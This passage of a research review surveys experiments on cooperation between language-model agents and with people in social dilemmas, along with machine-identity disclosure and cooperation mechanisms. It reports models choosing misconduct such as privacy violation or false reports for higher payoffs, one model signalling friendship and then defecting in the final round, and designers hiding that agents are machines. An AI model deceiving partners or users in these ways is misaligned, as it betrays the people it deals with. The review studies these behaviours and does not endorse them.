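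Suppose 88 customers want to buy the cleaner this month. In the prisoner's dilemma, two honest companies get 44 customers each. If only one uses a harmful formula, it gets 66 and its rival gets 22. If both use it, journalists notice, the market shrinks to 60, and each gets 30. The other two stories have the same payoffs.

The public goods version is less standard because contributing earns the pair no money. In all three stories, each of the two players gets back half of the combined contributions, so the multiplier m in the public goods formula given earlier is 1. A player loses half of whatever it contributes, and the only reason to contribute is the one given in the story, such as keeping a contract or making a safe product.

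The researchers tested each of the two games in four versions, against an opponent that always cooperated or one that always defected, and with or without a survival rule. They ran each of the 32 resulting configurations five times with each of nine models. Under the survival rule, a player that ended any month with less than 20 went bankrupt and the match stopped. The prompts gave the models no goal, and the models could see the last three rounds.

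The morality score is an average over the T rounds of a match:

score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T) / T.

In the prisoner's dilemma, x is 1 if the model cooperated and 0 if it defected. In the public goods game, x is the share of the endowment that the model contributed.

| Model | Score, neutral version | Score, moral stories | Relative payoff, moral stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | 24.4% |
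| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 32.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% | 49.3% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | 17.8% | 30.1% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 91.5% |

The models with higher morality scores earned less, almost entirely because of how morality and relative payoff are defined. Relative payoff measures where a model's earnings fell between the lowest and highest it could have earned in that round, given the opponent's move. In both games, full cooperation always earns the least and full defection the most. The two scores therefore add up to between 98 and 101 for every model in the table, and would for any other player.

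All nine models cooperated more when the game had a moral story, and most scored highest with the contract story and lowest with the user privacy story. The researchers call this order odd because a false report harms only the business partner, while the other two kinds of misconduct harm outsiders. They suggest that models cooperate more readily with a partner than with a competitor.

The story also changed how GPT-4o treated its opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma without the survival rule, GPT-4o reported truthfully in every round with a truthful partner and in 7% of rounds with a partner who lied. In the privacy story, which has the same payoffs, it respected privacy in 75% of rounds against a rival that violated privacy and in 40% against a rival that respected it. Part of this difference makes moral sense, because a partner who breaks a contract may release the other from it, but a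 rival's misconduct does not entitle a company to use people's private messages. The 40% is harder to interpret because it averages two runs in which GPT-4o always respected privacy and three in which it never did.

Every model scored lower in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game. With a truthful partner and no survival rule, DeepSeek-R1 always kept the contract in the public goods game and never kept it in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers suggest two explanations for the difference: models can contribute a little in the public goods game but not in the prisoner's dilemma, and a prompt that lists misconduct as an option may make it look acceptable. The first explanation does not fit DeepSeek-R1, which mostly contributed everything or nothing.

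The survival rule also lowered scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet always respected privacy in the prisoner's dilemma when its rival did too, but it did so in only 2% of rounds once bankruptcy was possible. Rewording the prompts changed the morality score by only 1.8 points on average in a check with two models and two configurations.

A model with a middling average score may still follow a clear strategy. Several models scored exactly one twelfth against a defector in all five runs. If matches lasted twelve rounds, as the pattern of scores suggests, these models cooperated once and then stopped, as tit for tat would. A tit-for-tat program would score 100% against the cooperator and 8% against the defector, for an average of 54%, while a player that tossed a coin each round would average about 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored close to 54% and matched its opponents' previous moves more closely than any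 other model did.

### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Two studies from 2025 found that this hinders cooperation in social dilemmas, even though careful reasoning can show that everyone loses if nobody contributes.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested GPT-4o in a single-round public goods game with four players and a pool that doubles. The model contributed in 96 of 100 runs. When asked to break the decision into fifteen steps, it contributed in 33. Five or six steps were enough to cause most of the drop, and asking the model to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect. Li and Shirado then compared a conventional and a reasoning model from each of four companies, again with 100 runs per game.

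| Conventional model → reasoning model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Cooperation fell in every pair, by between 3 and 98 points. The first three rows compare separate models, whose training may have differed in other ways. Only the Claude row compares one model with its reasoning switched off and on, and there the drop was at most 6 points.

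What a model reasons about probably matters as much as whether it reasons. GPT-4o wrote its own list of steps, and in one run that Li and Shirado describe, the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". In a single-round game, defecting is the rational choice for a model that sets itself this goal.

Defection is easier to call a failure when the game continues. Li and Shirado also had groups of four play ten rounds without telling the players how many there would be. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of only o1. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free riding, but each additional o1 player lowered the group's total. Groups with two of each model began with 57.5% cooperation and ended below 50%, because GPT-4o reduced its contributions by more than o1 raised its own.

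Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven agents played 15 rounds, starting each round with 20 tokens. They first chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not, then how much to put into their group's pool, which grew by 60%. In the group with sanctions, a player could spend one token either to take three from another player or to give another player one. The prompts did not give the agents a goal.

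The four conventional models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B) contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and none of them ever free rode, defined as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. People averaged 18.3 in the experiment that this test copies. OpenAI's reasoning models averaged between 5.4 and 12.6 tokens. Among them, o1-mini free rode 69% of the time and o1-preview 51%.

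However, longer reasoning does not always reduce cooperation. The average contribution of o3-mini rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest reasoning setting to 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest. It never free rode at the middle setting. At the highest, it free rode 30% of the time, but most of its other contributions were large. In MoralSim, o3-mini also scored higher than two models that answered without extended reasoning.

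### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

A model can also cooperate too much. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether models contribute because contributing helps. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds they put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everything they have left with probability p.

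If each player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each expects to keep 40(1 − p). These amounts are equal when p is 1/2, so the group does best to contribute nothing when the risk is lower and to reach the target exactly when it is higher. When p is zero, contributions are wasted because there is no catastrophe to prevent and the pool returns nothing, so neither caution nor concern for the others is a reason to contribute.

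Groups of six copies nevertheless did so with four of the five models. The table shows the average number of units each player gave up, first with the standard prompt and then with a prompt in which the model was told that only its own final payoff mattered.

| | No risk, standard prompt | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
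| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the standard prompt, four of the models contributed about an equal share whether the risk was 10% or 100%. People in the original experiment reached the target in half of the games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna, when given a selfish goal, contributed little at low risk and a full share at high risk. The standard prompt describes a "climate account" and hints at an equal split, but removing either one did not stop the wasted contributions.

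When asked in separate queries whether contributing or keeping everything would earn more, the Claude, Gemini and GPT models usually gave the right answer for the level of risk, but they went on contributing the same amount. Ignorance of which choice earns more therefore does not seem to be the main problem.

The models responded to their partners. In games with scripted partners who always gave 0, 2 or 4 units, the type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in what four of the models contributed, and the level of risk explained at most 5%. But after partners who always gave 4 had secured the target, Grok 4.20 contributed another 16 units on average and Qwen3-235B another 8. Some of this may be due to arithmetic errors, since the prompt listed every contribution but not the running total.

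A strategy that succeeds when all the players are the same model can also fail in a mixed group. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave exactly 2 units in almost every round, so groups made up only of Gemini players always reached the target of 120 units, with nothing to spare. Qwen3-235B usually gave 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. When one Qwen3-235B player joined five Gemini players, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 players could still reach it with a Qwen3-235B player because they gave more than they needed to.

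Huynh and colleagues chose models that companies might plausibly deploy in large numbers. The strongest models of late 2026 might behave differently.

### Instructions that spread through imitation

People who can choose their agents' instructions may copy whichever ones earn the most. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated this copying in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote strategies in ordinary language, then turned them into code, so the researchers could run groups of up to 256 players without querying a model for every move. The instructions used either a collective word, such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", or a selfish one, such as "opportunistic".

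That word had a large effect on how often the strategies cooperated. The researchers ran the public goods strategies against every possible history of a short four-player game. Claude's strategies cooperated 68% of the time with a collective instruction and 8% with a selfish one. The figures were 67% and 9% for GPT-5.4 Mini, and 39% and 14% for Gemini.

In the simulation of imitation, 512 users played in random groups and tended to copy the model and instruction of users who had earned more. When groups of four played the public goods game, 40% of users ended up with collective instructions, and the population achieved 65% of the possible welfare. In groups of 64, these figures fell to 11% and 4%. Selfish instructions also dominated groups of 64 in a collective-risk game and in a game about harvesting a shared resource. Willis and colleagues explain that small groups are more likely to consist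 entirely of cooperators by chance, and that these all-cooperator groups earn enough that others copy them.

The public goods game is also a harsher dilemma in the larger group. The pool doubles regardless of group size, so each unit contributed returns half a unit to the contributor in a group of four but only 1/32 of a unit in a group of 64. The experiment cannot separate the effect of group size from the effect of this stronger temptation not to contribute.

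Huynh and colleagues also simulated imitation, but they kept groups at six and varied the size of the population. When the whole population was a single group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B. Within one group, whoever contributes less always earns more, even if the group misses its target. At 90% risk, groups reached the target in 47% of games under this selection, compared with 76% if a model was picked at random. With 30 agents mixing at random, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at risks of 50% and 90%. A large population can therefore favour cooperation even though a large group makes it harder. In a large population, a model's success depends on how well its groups do as well as on whether it earns more than the other five players in each group.

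### Human totals without human rules

Some researchers want to use language models as stand-ins for people in experiments. In June 2026, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues tested this in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* by repeating a large human experiment with language models as the players. Each player had a place in a network and chose one move per round to play against all its neighbours. Exploiting a cooperative neighbour earned 10, mutual cooperation earned 7, and everything else earned nothing. The prompts called the moves GREEN and BROWN.

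The researchers tested nine open-weight models, whose cooperation levels differed widely. They continued with Llama 4 because it came closest to the human data. As with people, its cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, and the shape of the network made little difference. On a regular grid, Llama 4 agents cooperated 29% of the time and people 37%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the model for its overall fit.

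The model did much worse on a better test, which compared individual players. People differed from one another far more than the agents did. On the grid, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 0.17 for people and 0.07 for agents. The agents also followed different rules from people. The researchers measured how likely players were to cooperate given how many neighbours had just done so. For players who had cooperated in the previous round, the model's probabilities on the grid typically differed from the human ones by about 40 percentage points. For those who had defected, the model's trend was the opposite of the human one.

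Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that moved at random reduced the first error to about 26 points, but the agents still did not follow the rules that human players follow. A simulation with the wrong individual rules may get the total wrong under a new policy, even if it matched the old total, because the policy changes what individuals respond to.

### What a model writes and what it does

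In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (January 2026) gave separate scores to an agent's actions, its stated reasons and its messages to other players. They tested 11 models and 50 people in 24 games, from one-round dilemmas to bluffing games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored the stated reasons, although it was also one of the models tested. The researchers repeated part of the scoring with another judge and found the same main pattern.

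Reasoning models tended to score well on their reasons and poorly on their messages. In the hardest group of games, OpenAI's GPT-5 pro scored 82 for actions, 92 for reasons and 67 for messages, while people scored 81, 78 and 85. These scores measure social skill as the researchers define it, not how often a player cooperated.

In one match, a model's stated reasons and messages gave signs of a coming defection that its moves did not. Kimi-K2-Thinking played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.1, and both knew when the game would end. Kimi sent friendly messages and cooperated for nine rounds, then defected in the tenth. The judge's rating of self-interest in Kimi's stated reasons rose from 34 in the first three rounds to 63 in the next six and 94 in the last. Kimi had also avoided making any firm promise about the final round.

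A test that stopped after nine rounds would have recorded perfect cooperation. Gauthier's straightforward maximizer would also cooperate until the last round with a partner it expected to reciprocate, and its defection in that round would be enough to identify it without a judge. The model's stated reasons were an earlier warning sign, but Xie and colleagues caution that what a model writes may not reflect how it reached its decision.

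### Playing against one's own name

Two copies of a program can cooperate safely if each recognizes the other. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested whether language models change their behaviour when told they are playing against themselves. In August 2025, they had pairs of models play 20 rounds of a public goods game with 10 points per round and a multiplier of 1.6. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3-235B. The prompt said that the opponent was either "another AI agent" or, falsely, the model itself. It also either set no goal or told the model to serve the group or maximize its own payoff.

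In the first experiment, the effect depended on the players' goal. When both had the collective goal, being told it was playing against itself made each model contribute between 0.4 and 2.8 points less per round. When both had the selfish goal, it made each model contribute between 2.0 and 3.3 points more. One possible reason for the increase is that a selfish player that expects its opponent to make the same choice would get 16 points if both contributed everything, but only 10 if both contributed nothing. The decrease has no such explanation, and the models rarely mentioned playing against themselves in their reasoning.

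These effects were weaker in a second experiment, in which the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the opponent's name every round and no longer asked for reasons. In the same two conditions, all eight differences shrank to less than 0.7 points, and three changed direction. Long and Teplica interpret this as a weaker form of the same effect, but the changes of direction make that doubtful.

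Only the third experiment used real copies of the model, in groups of four. There, Claude Sonnet 4 with the collective goal contributed up to 2.5 points more when it was told it was playing against itself, whereas in both earlier experiments it had contributed slightly less. A name in the prompt can clearly change what a model does, but the direction of the change seems to depend on the rest of the prompt.

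### Why one model gets such different results

Two conventional models appear in several of the 2025 studies, though possibly in different versions. The table shows how often they cooperated or, in games where they could contribute part of their endowment, how much of it they gave.

| Test | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, one round (Li and Shirado) | 95% | 3% |
| Public goods game, one round (Li and Shirado) | 96% | 23% |
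| Public goods game with optional sanctions, 15 rounds (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues) | 69% | 72% |
| Both games, neutral version, scripted opponents (*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*) | 20% | 6% |
| Both games, moral stories, scripted opponents (*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*) | 68% | 23% |

The ranking of the models also varies between tests. DeepSeek-V3 seems to defect consistently in most of them, but it contributed slightly more than GPT-4o in the game with sanctions. Unlike the single-round games, that game gives a selfish player some reason to contribute, because others can punish it and there are more rounds to come. In MoralSim, the model can neither encourage its opponent to cooperate nor deter it from defecting, and half of the opponents always defect, so any tendency to retaliate lowers the score.

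The stated goal and the story around the game also change the result. Adding a sentence about the model's own payoff cut Claude Haiku 4.5's pointless contributions from about 20 units to almost none, and a moral story more than tripled GPT-4o's score. Leaving out the goal can also affect the result, because the model then has to infer what the researcher or user wants. GPT-4o may treat a bare public goods game as a question about how a decent person would act, and o1 as a problem with a correct answer. Researchers cannot tell from the moves alone whether two such models differ in their values or in how they interpreted the task.

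For the same reason, these studies cannot show whether newer models cooperate more than older ones. Qwen3-235B had the lowest score in MoralSim in May 2025 and never cooperated in the neutral version. In the collective-risk game of October 2026, it gave up 18 of its 40 units when there was nothing to gain. But the two studies used different games, prompts and opponents, and the later one used a version of the model without a reasoning mode. To measure a trend, researchers would have to give old and new models the same test, goal and opponents.

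## Experiments in which people play with cooperative machines

In the simulations, selfish learners exploited most of the agents with moral rewards, and people might exploit cooperative machines too. Experimenters test this by pairing each participant with another person or a machine and paying participants according to the points they earn.

### A learning algorithm that sends messages

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, first compared 25 algorithms in many kinds of repeated two-player games. The best, S++, chooses among a set of ready-made strategies. It keeps an aspiration level, an estimate of the average payoff it can earn, and considers only strategies that could earn that much. After a few rounds it adjusts the level based on what it has earned and chooses again. S++ soon cooperated with copies of itself, but with people it reached mutual cooperation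 in fewer than 30% of rounds.

The researchers then added prewritten messages so the algorithm could announce its plans and respond to its partner's proposals. In the last study, 66 volunteers played three repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, without knowing whether their partner was a person or the algorithm. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and the algorithm. The algorithm cooperated with people about as well as people did with each other.

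Two copies of the algorithm did better still. Crandall and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm's loyalty and honesty. It rarely abandoned cooperation once it was established, and it usually did what it said it would do. Many people broke off cooperation, which nearly always lowered their own payoff, and a sizable share broke promises. But the algorithm sent more threats and hostile messages than people did, and less praise.

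### What the label "machine" costs

Some of the same researchers then tested whether people would cooperate as much if they knew their partner was a machine. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either a person or S++, without exchanging messages. They told about half of each group the truth about their partner and lied to the rest.

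People cooperated in 46% of rounds with the algorithm S++ and 41% with a person, averaged over partners who were correctly and incorrectly labelled. But labelling a partner a "bot" lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, enough to cancel the algorithm's advantage. The label made no significant difference in the first round, but a gap appeared in the second and third rounds regardless of the partner's earlier choices. Experience with a cooperative machine did not close this gap.

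The label also affected the algorithm. S++ starts with an aspiration level equal to the payoff from mutual cooperation. This level fell during the game, and fell further when people knew they were playing a bot. A lower aspiration level makes S++ less likely to try for mutual cooperation, so people's reluctance to cooperate with a machine can make one that learns less cooperative too.

To remedy this, the researchers told another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot as a human. This had practically no effect.

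### Expecting cooperation and taking advantage of it

People might cooperate less with machines because they don't trust them, or because they don't mind exploiting them. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) separated these explanations in nine experiments with single-round games. The researchers told participants truthfully whether they were playing a human or an AI, and the AI cooperated as often as people had in the same game.

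In the prisoner's dilemma, a player got 100 points for defecting against a cooperator, 70 for mutual cooperation, 30 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating while the other defected. In the trust game, the first player could stop at 30 points each or let the second player choose between 70 each and taking 100 while the first got nothing. Each point was worth two cents.

| | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
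|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human, but cooperated less with it when they could gain by exploiting it. In the stag hunt, where defecting on a cooperator would have cut a player's payoff from 100 to 50, the difference in cooperation was not significant. So people seem to have cared more about the extra money than about beating the machine.

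The trust game provides the strongest evidence, because the second player already knows that the first has cooperated. The gaps in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken are less certain, because the researchers used one-sided tests and neither gap would reach the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test. However, the result was similar in a further game, in which one player could repay or exploit an unmistakable act of kindness. In that game, 43% repaid a human and 22% repaid an AI. Those who exploited the AI also felt less guilty than those who exploited a human.

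This pattern may not hold everywhere. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the 604 Americans from the earlier study. In the trust game, 56% of Japanese second players returned cooperation from an AI, and 66% returned it from a human. In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated with AIs and humans at almost the same rate (42% and 41%). Those who exploited an AI rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans.

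The researchers conclude that people in Japan do not exploit machines, which goes a little beyond their data. Among second players in the trust game and players in the prisoner's dilemma who expected cooperation, 61% cooperated with an AI and 69% with a human. The difference was not significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest gap. There is better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States, mainly from the trust game.

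### Language models as partners

This reluctance persists with fluent language models. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 3,552 people, in which the use of a model made people less fair, trusting, trustworthy and cooperative. But in each of two 2026 studies that let people talk to the model before they chose, people cooperated with it as much as with a human under some conditions.

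Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people each play seven matches of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory. Each match had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. The payoffs were 37 for defecting against a cooperator, 30 for mutual cooperation, 17 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Three groups knowingly played OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and a fourth played other people.

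| Partner and communication | Rounds in which people cooperated |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before each match | 84% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 85% |
| Another person, chat before every round | 76% |

These results do not contradict the finding that people exploit machines when doing so benefits them, because here it did not. GPT-5.2 nearly always opened with cooperation and mostly played like tit for tat. Against tit for tat, constant cooperation earns an average of 150 points per match and constant defection 105. Without chat, many people defected anyway, and when cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first. Chat let the model explain its rule, and one conversation was enough to get people to cooperate.

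The comparison with human partners is less reliable. The gap of about eight points between the last two rows was borderline statistically significant and shrank to three points in the last three matches. People also had 120 seconds to chat with the model but only 40 with another person. The two groups that chatted with GPT-5.2 played in Lancaster, and the other two played in Birmingham. The difference in city probably cannot explain the jump from 49% to 84%, but it could explain part of the eight-point gap.

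Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, removed the threat of retaliation by giving their 1,152 participants a new partner in each of ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Partners exchanged messages before playing. The researchers gave each language model agent one of three characters. "Cooperative" agents tried to help their partner, "selfish" agents looked after themselves, and "fair" agents balanced their own interest against the common one, with a slight preference for their own.

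When people knew they were dealing with machines, they cooperated about as much with fair agents as with human partners. Their cooperation was about half a standard deviation lower with cooperative agents than with humans, and almost one standard deviation lower with selfish agents.

Beliefs about other people may help explain why fair agents did better than more generous ones. The payoffs alone don't explain it, since defecting in a single round pays more against either type. Participants who met fair agents expected most others to cooperate with them, while those who met cooperative agents disagreed about whether others would return the kindness or exploit it. These beliefs predicted cooperation better than anything else in the survey, although people may also have based their answers on their own behaviour.

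### Promises, threats and retaliation

Fair agents sometimes broke their promises. Across all the agents, people cooperated most with those that did so occasionally, and the coefficients Wang and colleagues report imply a peak at about 18% of promises broken. This evidence doesn't justify building an agent that breaks 18% of its promises, because the researchers randomly assigned characters, not rates of promise-breaking, and the characters differed in many other ways. A better test would compare the fair agent with a version that makes the same moves but promises only what it is going to do.

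Anwar and Georgalos report that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. However, both results combine statements by people with statements by GPT-5.2, which made most of them. People made only about 23 of the 441 conditional promises in chats before a match. In the other chat group, people made at most 14 of the 108 threats whose condition was met. The results therefore mostly describe the model, which kept its promises but often did not punish defection after threatening to.

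An agent that never retaliates invites exploitation wherever people can gain by it, and Karpus and colleagues warn against advertising machines as unconditionally benevolent. But an agent can also retaliate for too long. Without chat, GPT-5.2 punished a defection for 2.4 rounds on average, often until the end of the match, and matches lasted about five rounds. With chat before every round, punishment fell to 0.85 rounds. *Trust within human-machine collectives* reports that bots gain less trust than people do by helping others and by punishing those who don't help. For repeated dealings, the evidence favours an agent that explains its rule, retaliates briefly and gives the other player a way to restore cooperation.

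### Letting an agent make the move

People can also have agents play for them. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) studied this in a collective-risk game. According to the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), groups succeeded more often when people chose a ready-made agent or programmed their own. The review also cites experiments in which people bargained more fairly through a programmed agent and cooperated more in public goods games.

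One possible reason is that delegation makes people choose a whole rule in advance, as Gauthier's agents choose a disposition, so they can't give in to temptation halfway through. Delegation may also prevent mistakes. In the evolutionary model of *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma*, players do better when an agent perfectly carries out a slightly flawed strategy than when they choose each round themselves and make mistakes.

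A person who delegates to a language model may not know what rule it will follow, so these benefits may not carry over. Secrecy also seems to affect whether people delegate. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) summarizes the experiment with 3,552 people as showing that they tend to delegate to a model when nobody reveals its use. People may therefore want to use models themselves but react badly when others do. How often people actually delegate such decisions is unclear, and *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) calls the evidence uneven.

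### Whether a machine should say what it is

If disclosing that an agent is a machine lowers cooperation by ten points, its designer has a reason to hide it. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that the people who deal with the machine should make this choice. But a machine can't ask someone for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a machine, so people would have to agree on a general policy beforehand. The researchers compare this to orchestra auditions behind a screen, which reduced discrimination against women.

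The comparison has limits, as they acknowledge. The screen serves fairness as well as efficiency, whereas hiding that a partner is a machine may conflict with respect for the person deceived. The jury also knows the screen is there. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt told Nature Middle East (2019) that people should have a right to know they are dealing with a machine in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

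Hiding that a partner is a machine could also reduce cooperation between people. In the 2019 experiment, people cooperated less with a human partner if they wrongly believed the partner was a bot. If machines often passed as human, people would have reason to suspect human strangers too, and the resulting loss of cooperation between people would offset some of the cooperation that the machines gained.

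How much disclosure reduces cooperation also depends on the agent's design. People cooperated with fair agents as much as with humans, even when told the agents were machines, and Wang and colleagues report the same main results when they did not reveal what the partner was. Designers who worry about disclosure should therefore try improving the agent's communication before resorting to deception. Better communication may not help when there is no time to talk, as when a self-driving car meets another driver on a narrow road.

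### From the laboratory to deployed agents

Because experimenters assign partners and labels at random, they can show that a label or a conversation changes what people do. The size of the effect outside the laboratory is much harder to predict. Players in the 2021 trust experiment could earn at most two dollars from a game, and participants in the GPT-5.2 study took home about £15 on average. Higher stakes would increase both the temptation to exploit a machine and the amount a player would forfeit by losing a useful partner.

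In many games, it is also unclear who loses when a machine loses. von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed the instructions of earlier experiments and found that experimenters had told participants very different things about the machine's earnings. In their own experiment with 1,198 people, participants reciprocated much more when they knew that a person would receive the machine's payoff. A deployed agent often acts for somebody, so games in which nobody receives the machine's earnings may overstate how readily people would exploit it. But people still exploited the AI in a version of the trust game where its earnings went to an institution, so it may matter whether the beneficiary is a person or a company.

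Other differences could make exploitation worse. Participants interact with an agent for less than an hour and can only choose between two moves. Users of a deployed agent can start new conversations, try different stories and tell each other what works. If the agent retaliates within a conversation but forgets it afterwards, they can exploit it again in the next one. A field trial would need to follow the same users for months and record what the agent's owner loses as well as how often people cooperate.

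## Changing the rules of the game instead of the agent

Someone who runs a marketplace for AI agents can set the rules for how the agents interact, even without control over their goals. If those rules make cooperation serve each agent's own interests, selfish agents have a reason to cooperate and nobody needs to build moral ones. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, the computer scientist Emanuel Tewolde defends this approach and calls it "morality-agnostic".

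A cooperation mechanism changes the rules of the game instead of the agent. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four such mechanisms: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. Each still lets players act as they could before, and none adds any payoff from outside the game.

### Four mechanisms in the cap game

If the cap game is repeated, tit for tat makes cooperation worthwhile when the chance of another round is above 1/3, but Bill may doubt that Rose will carry out the punishment. If she copied his defection, they would take turns exploiting each other and she would average 2 points a round, whereas if she overlooked it, she would return to 3. Under grim trigger, a harsher rule, a player cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever. The threshold is still 1/3, but the threat is credible because once each player expects the other to defect from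 then on, defecting is the best reply.

With reputation, Bill meets a new partner every round, and each partner can look up his past. Suppose players start in good standing, lose it permanently if they defect on a partner in good standing, and get cooperation only while they keep it. Such a defection then earns Bill 4 once and 1 in every later round, as under grim trigger. But if Bill defected last round, his new partner also needs the record of the player he defected on to tell whether he cheated an honest player or refused to cooperate with a cheat.

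A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who hands over their move. Its rule is public. In the cap game, a good rule is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. Bill's payoffs are then:

| | Rose delegates | Rose cooperates herself | Rose defects herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill delegates | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Bill cooperates himself | 0 | 3 | 0 |
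| Bill defects himself | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Delegating never earns Bill less than defecting, and it earns him 2 points more if Rose delegates too. The mediator resembles the text-matching programs, which cooperate only with players who have submitted the same program.

Mediators need more careful rules in larger groups. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a naive mediator in a three-player public goods game got two learning agents to commit to it, and the third exploited them. With further constraints on the mediator, the group reached its best outcome.

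Contracts change the payoffs through payments between the players. Suppose Bill and Rose agree that anyone who defects pays the other 2 points. If Rose cooperates, Bill gets 3 by cooperating and 4 − 2 = 2 by defecting. If Rose defects, he gets 0 + 2 = 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, because the two payments cancel out. Cooperation is now the dominant move, and any payment above 1 would have the same effect. *Get It in Writing* (2022) tested contracts like this on selfish learning agents, any of which could veto a proposed contract, and got close to the best possible results in several environments.

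Each player's power to veto a contract matters for cooperation. In CoopEval, a contract takes effect only if everyone signs. According to Tewolde and colleagues, Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that payments each player can promise without the other's consent do not bring about cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

### One theorem for all four

Tewolde and colleagues unify known results in a single theorem. If every player prefers some outcome of a game to one of its equilibria, then each of the four mechanisms has an equilibrium in which the players get the payoffs of the better outcome. For repetition and reputation, this also requires a high enough chance of another round.

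These equilibria are "subgame perfect", which means that nobody gains by deviating at any point, even after somebody has broken the pattern. They therefore don't depend on threats that nobody would want to carry out. Reputation meets this standard only when players can also trace the records of past partners. If players see only each other's records, the proof gives an ordinary equilibrium, which may depend on such threats.

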